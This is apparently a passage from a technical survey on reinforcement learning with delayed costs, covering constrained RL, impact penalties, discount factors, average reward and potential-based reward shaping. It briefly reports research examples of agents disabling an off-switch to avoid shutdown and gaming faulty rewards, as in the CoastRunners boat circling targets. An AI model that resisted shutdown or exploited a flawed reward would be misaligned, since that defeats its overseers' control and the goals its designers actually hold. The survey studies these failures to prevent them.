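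Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, add the critic's estimate to the cost so far and multiply the reward by a weight that depends on the total. With a limit of 25, the weight is almost exactly 1 at a total of 15, then 0.67 at 24, zero at 25 and −2 at 26. (The scheme presumes positive rewards, because a negative weight would turn a penalty into a bonus.)

They tested the new method on six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gym, with a limit of 25 safety violations per episode of up to 1,000 steps. Each method trained for 10 million steps, and the results average three runs. A standard learner that ignored costs went well over the limit on all six tasks, and so did Constrained Policy Optimization, an established method designed to stay within such limits. The new method, a Lagrangian learner and one other method all stayed close to the limit, and the new method earned the most reward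 of the three on every task. But violations in these tasks register as soon as they happen, so the experiment doesn't show how well a critic learns costs that arrive hundreds of steps later.

### Preserving options when the resource is unknown

Prices and caps both require someone to name the resource. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method for cases where nobody can, called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_m$, which can be random. For each, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the return it could get on that reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty is the total change compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

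$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

The agent then maximises

$$R(s,a) - \mu\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Q_i(s,\varnothing),$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that damage to equipment gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designer failed to write down. In small grid worlds, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects.

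The penalty can understate delayed effects. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is on. Under that reward, disabling the switch at the first step has a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Doing nothing at the first step has a value of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because $Q_i$ assumes the best action afterwards and the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty is the difference, which is 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would have given a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments.

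Their remedy is to use a model of the environment to simulate both choices further ahead, in what are called rollouts. In one rollout the agent disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps. In the other it does nothing throughout and is shut down. Comparing the auxiliary values at the end of the two rollouts gives a large penalty. The version with rollouts passed all five of the paper's tests, while the version without a model failed the off-switch test.

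Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for keeping possible future tasks within reach. The extra reward in state $s$ is

$$\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s),$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$ and $V_i(s)$ is higher the sooner the agent could complete it. $D(s)$ is 1 at the end of the current task and $1-\gamma$ before that, and $\beta$ sets the weight. Used alone, this reward made an agent in a simulated restaurant take sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eaten sushi is no use for later tasks. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give no credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway under a default policy, such as doing nothing. In a puzzle with three boxes, an ordinary agent caused three side effects per episode and one with a learned approximation of the new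 reward caused about one.

They also found a delayed effect that rollouts miss. An agent has to open a door to leave the house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalises the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving it open. A machine that needs a cooling run after each hard run would pose the same problem, as the agent would take the penalty for the hard run and then skip the cooling run.

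Krakovna and colleagues solve this by comparing the agent with one that has followed the default policy from the start. Turner and colleagues had rejected that comparison because it can lead an agent to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to be destroyed. The choice of comparison therefore depends on whether the designer worries more about damage the agent fails to prevent or about good results it undoes. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) later extended the method to larger simulated worlds and described the problem as a game in which a person reveals the true goal only after the agent has begun to act.

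### How each method goes wrong

Mispricing wear can reduce profit even when the model of wear is perfect. Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues (2024), in *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging*, simulated a grid battery that buys and sells electricity. Operators often price wear at the battery's purchase cost, so that losing half its usable life counts as half that cost. In the simulation, a wear price that did not match the lost future revenue could cut profit by 30–50%. The best price was about six times the purchase-cost figure, or three times with interest at 5%, because the battery would earn several times what it had cost. Setting the price from a running average of revenue per unit of wear came within 0.1% of the best profit, assuming that future electricity prices resemble recent ones.

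Even that average can set the price too low. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen, 2026) constructs a simple case in which the right price was about 0.87 but the average tended towards 0.41, because idle days, which earn nothing, pulled it down. The agent used up the battery too early and earned 140, when 174 was possible. Dividing total revenue by total wear gives idle days less influence. An agent that used this estimate, and raised the price whenever wear ran ahead of budget, earned 171.

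A reward can also charge for an action too early. In a supply-chain task from *BAGEN* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, goods bring in revenue four to six steps after production. The reward leaves out production costs because including them would make the task almost myopic. If production were charged immediately, an agent with a short horizon would count the expense but not the later revenue.

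An agent trained under a cap usually meets it only on average. Suppose the machine may make five hard runs in a 20-step shift, and the agent runs hard on a random quarter of steps. The average is exactly five, but 38% of shifts go over. If a sixth hard run breaks the part, the cap fails to protect it in those shifts. Zhang and Guo's results have the same limitation, because an average close to 25 violations allows many episodes above 25. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises each episode that goes over the limit. *Saute RL* (2022) also enlarges the state, and is meant to keep the agent within the limit almost surely. Both methods require the agent to observe the cost as it builds up, so the machine would need a wear gauge.

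Preserving options tends to make the agent too cautious. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty was 1 and the reward for reaching the goal was $1 - \mu$. When $\mu$ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal. The penalty also applies to improvements, so an agent could lose reward for servicing the machine.

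Excessive caution is easy to notice because the work doesn't get done. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Krakovna and colleagues similarly chose the largest penalty weight that still let the agent complete its task. When costs appear late, though, the designer would have to wait at each setting until the damage had time to appear. Otherwise, the first useful setting might be one that wears out the machine.

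## Discounting and short horizons

Even with the repair bill in its reward, an agent that discounts runs the machine hard whenever 2 exceeds $5\gamma^d$. Solving for the delay gives the break-even point

$$d^* = \frac{\ln(5/2)}{\ln(1/\gamma)},$$

which is about 91 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 916 at $\gamma = 0.999$. With a delay of 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, running hard for ever raises the agent's discounted return by 17. Yet once the first bills arrive, the agent collects 3 less on every step than it would have by running gently.

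### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, called the effective horizon. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that the usual choice for simulated robots, $\gamma = 0.99$, gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, while researchers judge the robots over 1,000. About 37% of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, so it is not a sharp cut-off. Hutter (2006) uses a shorter measure in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, the number of steps that carry half the total weight, which is 69 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

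| γ | Effective horizon | Break-even delay for the machine | Weight of a cost 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 | 0.00004 |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 366 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 916 | 0.37 |

The break-even delay grows slowly with the size of the penalty because it depends on the penalty's logarithm. At $\gamma = 0.99$, multiplying the penalty by ten adds 229 steps to the delay.

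Raising $\gamma$ works better. In a finite problem, the best discounted policy is also best without discounting once $\gamma$ exceeds a critical value below 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for tasks of limited length. For the machine with a delay of $d$ steps, the critical value is $0.4^{1/d}$, which is 0.912 for ten steps and 0.9991 for 1,000. A designer who doesn't know the delay can't calculate the critical value. Raising $\gamma$ a little to see whether the behaviour changes isn't safe either, because the best policy can change more than once as $\gamma$ rises. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example with two branches in which the left is best for very small and very large $\gamma$ and the right is best in between.

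### A statement of values or a training aid

Sometimes the discount factor expresses what people want. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a patient with type 2 diabetes who wants tight control of blood sugar before an important event and more cautious treatment at other times. The patient could set $\gamma$ to match. A discount factor can also represent the chance that the task will end. If the machine's owners had a 1% chance on each step of selling it along with its unpaid bills, $\gamma = 0.99$ would be right for them. Some designers shorten an agent's horizon as a safety measure.

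More often, designers use discounting to make training work. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but that lowering it makes deep reinforcement learning much more stable, even when the objective has no discounting. Designers who lower it for this reason train the agent on a different objective from the one they use to judge it.

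There is a further mismatch inside the training algorithm. Many methods adjust the policy $\pi$ by following a gradient, the direction in which the return rises fastest. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, this direction is the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)$ is the discounted return after action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Most practitioners leave out the factor $\gamma^t$, so that late steps of an episode influence the policy as much as early ones. But $Q_\gamma$ still discounts whatever follows each action, so the update still values a hard run at $2 - 5\gamma^d$. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) shows that the shortened formula need not be the gradient of any function. In one of its examples, training approaches the policy that is best with discounting and worst without it. Running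 the machine hard for ever is such a policy when the delay exceeds the break-even point.

Discounting shrinks late benefits too. In language-model agents that work in turns, *ProCredit* (2026) finds that each extra turn cuts the credit of earlier turns by $1-\gamma$ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come, or 5% of that value at $\gamma = 0.95$. The trained models used fewer turns and lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks.

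### Why long horizons are hard to train on

With $\gamma$ below 1, the standard update for a value function is a contraction, meaning that each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the mathematical advantages of discounting. The guarantee weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 230 rounds at 0.99 and 2,300 at 0.999.

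Long horizons also make it harder to tell actions apart. Suppose a gentle run of the machine earns 10 and bills arrive after ten steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of running gently is about 1,000, and a single hard run changes it by 2.52, or 0.25%. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the value is about 10,000 and the change is only 0.03%. A neural network that estimates values with an error of 1% will miss both differences, but the smaller one is far harder to learn. Tang and colleagues suspect that these shrinking differences, together with noisier estimates, explain why simply raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 rarely works.

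Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tried to separate the two causes. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates values. On simulated robots scored without discounting, they gave the critic discount factors $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 1, and the best-performing value was always below 1. They then reduced the noise by sampling several actions in each state and averaging the results. Performance at $\gamma = 1$ fell sharply in four of six tasks, although this is where the change should have helped most if noise were the whole problem. This suggests that the critic's value function generalised poorly to states outside its training data.

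Long-horizon training can also damage short-range skills. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trained policies to reach goals taken from later points in recorded behaviour. At test time, a perfect planner gave every policy a series of nearby goals. Training on distant goals made policies that imitated the recordings perform much worse, but had less effect on those trained by reinforcement learning. A distant goal gives little information about the next action because many routes lead to it, so the policy learns to rely less on its goal.

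### PPO on long reasoning tasks

In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022), Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested whether discounting makes agents short-sighted when rewards are frequent and exploration is easy. In the first task, a simulated robot had up to 2,000 steps to visit 15 zones, earning a reward of 1 for each new zone and a bonus for finishing early. The second task, TimedTSP, also gave each zone a deadline, and missing one ended the episode. The third task was to make six zones the same colour.

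In one study, PPO was trained on three tasks with $\gamma$ at 0.99, 0.9975 and 1, and evaluated on the undiscounted return. Lower discount factors gave better results on all three tasks, even though $\gamma = 1$ matched the true objective. When a fixed policy was run repeatedly from the same starting state, the variance of the undiscounted return rose steeply with episode length, while the variance of the return discounted at $\gamma = 0.99$ stayed low.

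Li and colleagues changed the critic so that it predicted the variance of the return as well as its average, and made smaller updates where the variance was high. With this change, undiscounted training matched or beat ordinary discounted PPO. They also built a two-level agent, in which an undiscounted upper level chose the next zone and a discounted lower level steered towards it. The average returns on TimedTSP were as follows.

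| Agent | Return at γ = 0.99 | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO trained at γ = 0.99 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
| PPO with the new critic, trained at γ = 1 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| Two-level agent | 0.91 | 21.95 |

Of the three agents, the discounted one did best at what it had trained on but worst at the task. In one difficult layout, where two zones were about to expire, it always went to the nearest zone first, and most of its attempts soon failed. The undiscounted agent went straight to the two expiring zones.

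The two-level agent does well partly because its upper level makes far fewer decisions, so a consequence 1,000 steps away may be only a few decisions away. But a person had to identify the zones as the right units, and general methods that learn their own units did no better than plain PPO. Discounting was not PPO's only weakness, since the two-level agent beat discounted PPO on the colour task by both measures.

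Tang and colleagues instead correct short-horizon values towards a longer horizon. Their first-order correction from $\gamma$ to a higher $\gamma'$ gives a reward $d$ steps away a weight of

$$\gamma^d + d\,(\gamma'-\gamma)\,\gamma^{d-1}.$$

A first-order approximation of a 0.999 discount factor, expanded around 0.99, moves the machine's break-even delay from 91 to about 191 steps. Further terms would bring it closer to the exact value of 916, but each one has to be estimated from samples and can add noise.

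### Cutting the horizon off

Discounting leaves a late cost with some weight, however small. Many methods that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour score only short segments of it, which can leave a late cost with no weight. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) proves that a policy learned this way can be arbitrarily bad.

In their counterexample, an agent makes $H+1$ choices, earning 1 for each greedy choice and 0 for each patient one. If it has been greedy even once, it receives a penalty of $M$ at the end, just after the period that the shortened objective covers. An agent that is always greedy therefore gets the highest possible score on that objective, $H+1$, but its true return is $H+1-M$, while an agent that is always patient gets 0. Since $M$ can be any size, so can the loss. A discounted learner would respond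 to a large enough $M$, but a learner that never counts the penalty will not.

Looking further ahead after the first choice would not help either, because the penalty is certain by then and the agent may as well collect the remaining rewards. With the machine, though, stopping late still saves money because each hard run adds its own cost.

Nidadala and Guthi's result applies to returns that exclude all reward after the end of the segment. Adding the estimated value of the last state, as is done for training cut-offs, can work here too, but only if the estimate comes from longer experience. If the segments leave out the choice itself, more data of the same kind cannot help. In another of their examples, the first action determines the final reward, but every segment starts after that action and looks the same whichever action the agent took.

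### Maximising the average reward

An agent can do without a discount factor by maximising its average reward per step over an unlimited future,

$$\bar r = \lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t.$$

Each hard run nets −3 however long the delay is, so running gently is always better. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) notes that Sutton and Barto want this objective to be the field's default.

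To choose single actions, the agent uses differential values, which add up how far future rewards lie above or below the average:

$$V(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_t - \bar r \mid s_0 = s\bigr].$$

For a gently run machine, this is −5 times the number of unpaid bills. One more hard run therefore gains 2 and loses 5.

Hutter proves that if the long-run average exists and the discounted value, rescaled so that its weights add up to 1, also converges, the two limits are equal. Once the bills have started to arrive, a machine run hard is therefore worth $g-3$ per step at any discount factor, compared with $g$ for one run gently. A designer can use this as a check by comparing policies after they have run for longer than the longest delay. The discounted agent goes wrong because it decides one step at a time and treats the bills already on their way as fixed.

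The average also misses some costs, because nothing confined to a finite stretch of time affects it. An agent that runs the machine hard for a million steps and gently from then on has the same average as one that runs it gently from the start. A single late loss, however large, doesn't change the average either. Comparing the differential values of policies with equal averages would break such ties.

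Hutter's example shows how an agent that doesn't discount can postpone an action forever. The agent gets nothing until it first takes the action, and if it does so at step $k$, it receives a single reward of $(k-1)/k$. Waiting therefore always increases the reward slightly. With a lifetime of $m$ steps, the best plan is to act on the last one, and as $m$ grows without limit, the agent never acts and gets no reward. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ would act at about step 10 and receive 0.9.

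The average may also fail to exist. If the operator runs the machine hard for one step, gently for two, hard for four, gently for eight, and so on, the share of hard runs keeps swinging between one third and two thirds.

Most average-reward algorithms assume that every policy eventually settles into the same set of recurring states wherever it starts, but lasting damage can violate this assumption. If running a machine hard can break it permanently, for example, a policy that always runs it gently will keep a working machine working but leave a broken one broken. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) offers algorithms that drop the assumption, though they require information about which states can be reached from which others.

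A common way to satisfy the assumption is to restart the process with a small probability $p$ at each step. For the machine, this reintroduces discounting if a restart cancels the costs still to come. A hard run is then worth $2 - 5(1-p)^d$ on average, the same as with a discount factor of $1-p$.

Learning is also harder to analyse. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that the update for average-reward values is not a contraction under any norm, the usual measure of the size of an error. One reason is that the equations still hold when the same constant is added to every differential value, so an error of that kind never shrinks. *Achieving $\varepsilon^{-2}$ Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using a measure tailored to each problem, under which a slightly modified update is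 a contraction.

Hutter prefers a discount that becomes less steep as the agent ages. If the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/k^2$, the agent looks about as far ahead as it has already lived. If bills arrive after 1,000 steps, it would run the machine hard for its first 1,720 steps and gently from then on. Nobody has to choose a horizon in advance, but the owners must pay the bills from those first 1,720 steps.

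### Giving a short-sighted agent a different reward

If a designer can't lengthen the agent's horizon, changing its reward may do instead. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate the designer's reward, which measures success, from the agent's reward, which guides its behaviour. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, states the designer's task as

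$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(h) \mid h \text{ produced by the agent using } R\bigr],$$

where $h$ is the history of what happens and $U(h)$ is the designer's return from it. The designer's own reward is among the candidates, so the best choice can't do worse.

In the 2010 experiment, an agent searched for worms in three dead-end corridors, and the designer's reward was 1 for each worm eaten. The agent planned a limited number of steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, every action looked equally good and the agent moved at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently in the same place, which made it search systematically. At some planning depths, the bonus helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead. Once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no other reward could do better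 than the designer's.

The best reward for the agent can reverse the designer's preferences. In another of Sorg's examples, a worm was worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish 1, but catching a fish meant carrying a worm to the water without eating it. The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn this. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward penalised eating fish and rewarded eating worms, because too little time remained to benefit from fishing. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a way to adjust the agent's reward while the agent is acting.

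### Rewards tuned to one discount factor

A reward that compensates for one agent's limits may not suit another agent. Suppose the machine's bills take 200 steps to arrive and the agent uses $\gamma = 0.99$. If the true bill is 5, entering it as 37.3 in the agent's reward makes the agent weigh it correctly. If someone later raises $\gamma$ to 0.999, the agent will count the bill as 30.6 and refuse hard runs that would earn the owners up to six times their cost. At $\gamma = 0.98$, it will count the bill as 0.66 and run the machine hard again.

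In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how common such dependence is. Their agent moved around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and could eat only when it was not thirsty. They scored it by the number of steps on which it was not hungry. They tested 5,196 reward functions with a simple learning algorithm at discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5. Each reward function had four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

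The rankings of the reward functions at different discount factors were almost unrelated. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.07 between 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. One reward function gave −1 in every state except the one where the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, where it gave 0.1. Over 1,000 further trials, it scored much worse with a longer horizon, roughly 13,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$ compared with 94,000 at 0.8. These scores are totals over all of training, so they reflect how fast the agent learned as well as what it learned. The evidence also comes from a single small grid.

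Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward for the same task. For 53% of them, the best policy under their reward and discount factor failed the task in at least one grid layout. Most had set each number by judging how good that state was, without working out how the rewards would add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, to reward partial progress, and the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever.

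## Reward shaping that charges a late cost at the time of the action

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Designers use it when the rewards that matter come too late or too rarely to learn from easily. For a late cost, the designer could penalize the agent for the repair when it runs the machine hard instead of when the bill arrives. But extra rewards can change which behaviour is best, as they did for the hungry agent, which stayed at the water forever because of a bonus for partial progress.

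### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, the agent earned a reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and paid no penalty when it moved further off. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the reward on part of each circle and lost nothing on the rest.

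The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give an example in which a bicycle moves between four positions on the way to a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, the final move to the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. One move forward and one move back therefore total −2. If the designer adds 3 for every forward move, the same pair totals 1, and an agent that repeats it for long enough collects more reward than it would by finishing. Subtracting 3 for every backward move returns the total to −2, so the agent loses reward by going back and forth.

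### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer attaches a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state. On each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the agent's own discount factor. Adding $F$ to any reward function leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

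Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof. Add up the extra rewards over $N$ steps, discounting them as the agent does:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once with the same weight, so these terms cancel in a telescoping sum. If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, then $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, and the agent does not choose that state. The return of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount. The differences between their returns stay the same, so a policy that was nearly the best remains nearly the best.

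Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer must fix the extra reward without knowing how the environment responds to actions, any extra reward that lacks the potential form will change the best policy for some environment and some original reward. Jenner and colleagues show that this remains true even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, provided that whenever two different states can follow the present one, different actions might lead to them.

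In a particular task, many extra rewards outside the potential form also leave the best policy unchanged. For example, no potential can produce a bonus of 1 for every hard run of the machine, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ and costs that arrive after ten steps, this bonus only reduces the loss from a hard run from 2.52 to 1.52, and gentle running is still best. With a delay of 60 steps, however, the same bonus turns a loss of 0.74 into a gain of 0.26. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that preserves the best policies even when the extra rewards are outside the potential form and their totals depend on what the agent does. This is consistent with the 1999 result, which concerns rewards that must be safe without any further assumptions about the task.

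### Bringing the repair bill forward

For the machine, let each bill due in $k$ steps contribute $-5\gamma^k$ to the potential $\Phi$, which is zero when no bills are outstanding. A single hard run then has the following effects compared with a gentle one.

| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hard run | +2 | $-5\gamma^d$ | $2-5\gamma^d$ |
| Each step of waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
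| The bill arrives | −5 | +5 | 0 |

At each step of the wait, the bill's potential moves from $-5\gamma^k$ to $-5\gamma^{k-1}$. Multiplying the new potential by $\gamma$ gives the old one, so the extra reward is zero. When the agent pays the bill, the potential returns from −5 to zero, and the resulting extra reward of +5 cancels the payment.

This potential is the value function of a gently run machine minus the constant $g/(1-\gamma)$. Klassen's slides recommend the best achievable value function as the ideal potential, since all the long-run consequences of an action then show up in the reward for that step. The crude learner, which compares actions by their same-step reward and so drifted towards hard running, would now get the right difference between them on its first try. Such shaping can solve the problem of linking the bill to the action that caused it, provided the designer knows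 the bill and the state records it.

This shaping does not correct for discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of 50 steps, the charge is 3.03, so a hard run is worth −1.03 and the agent runs the machine gently. With a delay of 200 steps, the charge is only 0.67, so a hard run is worth +1.33, the same as without shaping, and the agent runs the machine hard.

A bigger charge does not help as long as it keeps the potential form. Suppose $\Phi$ is −5 for every unpaid bill, however far off. Running the machine hard then brings an immediate penalty of 4.95, but the agent gets back $5(1-\gamma)$, or 0.05, on each step it waits. With a delay of 200 steps, these refunds are worth 4.28 at the time of the run, so the total, 2 − 4.95 + 4.28, is again 1.33. An agent trained this way might run the machine gently at first and later learn to run it hard.

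To make the agent count the bill in full, the designer has to give up the theorem's guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the extra reward is $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, without the $\gamma$, and $\Phi$ is again −5 for each unpaid bill. The agent then loses 5 at once, gets no extra reward while it waits, and gets 5 back to cover the bill when it arrives. A hard run is therefore worth −3 for any delay and any discount factor. This penalty on hard runs changes the best policy, in this case to the one the owners wanted.

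Shaping also cannot supply a cost that the reward omits. Suppose the reward counts only the machine's output, with the original potential and a delay of ten steps. Shaping subtracts 4.52 at the time of a hard run, then adds 5 when the unrecorded bill arrives. Because the reward contains no bill for the +5 to cancel, it becomes a bonus. Discounted over ten steps, that bonus is worth 4.52 at the time of the run, which offsets the initial charge and leaves the hard run worth 2. A designer who watched only the first few steps would see the charge for hard runs and might think the problem solved.

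The same limit applies when the reward leaves out the point of the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The game does not directly reward progress around the course, but OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

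The bicycle task had a proper goal in addition to its faulty bonus, so correcting the bonus was enough. In the boat race, the faulty score was the entire reward. Replacing it with a potential-based reward would remove the incentive to circle, but every policy would then have the same return, including one that never left the start. The designer would still have to add a reward for finishing the race.

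### When the episode ends

The proof relied on the last potential, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, shrinking to zero. In a task that stops after a limited number of steps, it does not, and the agent's actions affect which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first earns a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is $1000\gamma$ for entering the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the second. The agent therefore picks the first, which earns no real reward, whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

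Grześ proves that setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends solves this problem, including when the episode ends only because time has run out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Leaving out the extra reward on the final move is not enough, because the same difference in potential could occur one state earlier.

Setting the final potential to zero preserves the optimal policy for the reward as written, but the owners may not want that policy when costs arrive late. In the 30-step machine task, it refunds the charges for all unpaid bills on the last step, so a far-sighted agent still runs the machine hard for the last ten steps. If the designer leaves the final potential at its usual value, the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ serves as the final charge for unpaid bills. Shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal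 policy, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent runs the machine gently to the end.

If a simulator reset interrupts a task that would have continued, and the learner therefore adds the estimated value of the last state, that state's potential should stay as it is. The estimate already has $\Phi$ subtracted from it, so the subtracted term and the potential cancel.

### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains the theorem in another way. The proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the return expected after each action in each state. After every step, it moves the entry for that state and action part of the way towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the largest entry for the next state.

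Wiewiora compares two such learners. One starts from a table $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the extra reward $F$. The other receives no extra reward but starts from $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$. Let $\Delta Q$ be the total change in an entry since the start. If both learners have made the same changes so far, the error that drives the next change is, for both of them,

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\bigl[Q_0(s',a')+\Delta Q(s',a')\bigr] - Q_0(s,a) - \Delta Q(s,a).$$

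The two potentials enter the first learner's error through the extra reward and the second learner's error through its starting table. Given the same experience, the tables therefore change by the same amounts and continue to differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Most learners choose actions by comparing the entries within a state, so the two will behave alike.

A potential is a first guess at the value function, and experience gradually corrects it. If the values are stored in a table, the designer can use the guess as the starting values and leave the rewards unchanged. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous and there is no table.

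A bad guess at the potential does not change the best policy, but it can make learning very slow. If the starting values are too low, the time a learner needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially. In the machine example, suppose the designer gets the sign wrong and sets the potential to $+5\gamma^k$ for each unpaid bill. With a delay of ten steps, a hard run now earns 6.52 at once and the bill doubles to 10. Gentle running is still better by 2.52, but this is harder to learn because the immediate gain from a hard run is now more than three times the original 2.

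People often give advice as instructions, such as "move right or down", rather than as a number for each state. A method published in 2015 learns a potential from such advice during training. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed that this method can change which policy is best, although its inventors believed that starting the potential at zero would prevent this. The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state. After the shaping rewards telescope, the current potential remains, not the initial one, so it can favour one action over another. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer made learning faster. They propose instead to bias the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and gradually reduce that bias to zero.

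### Potential-based and direct shaping on a running robot

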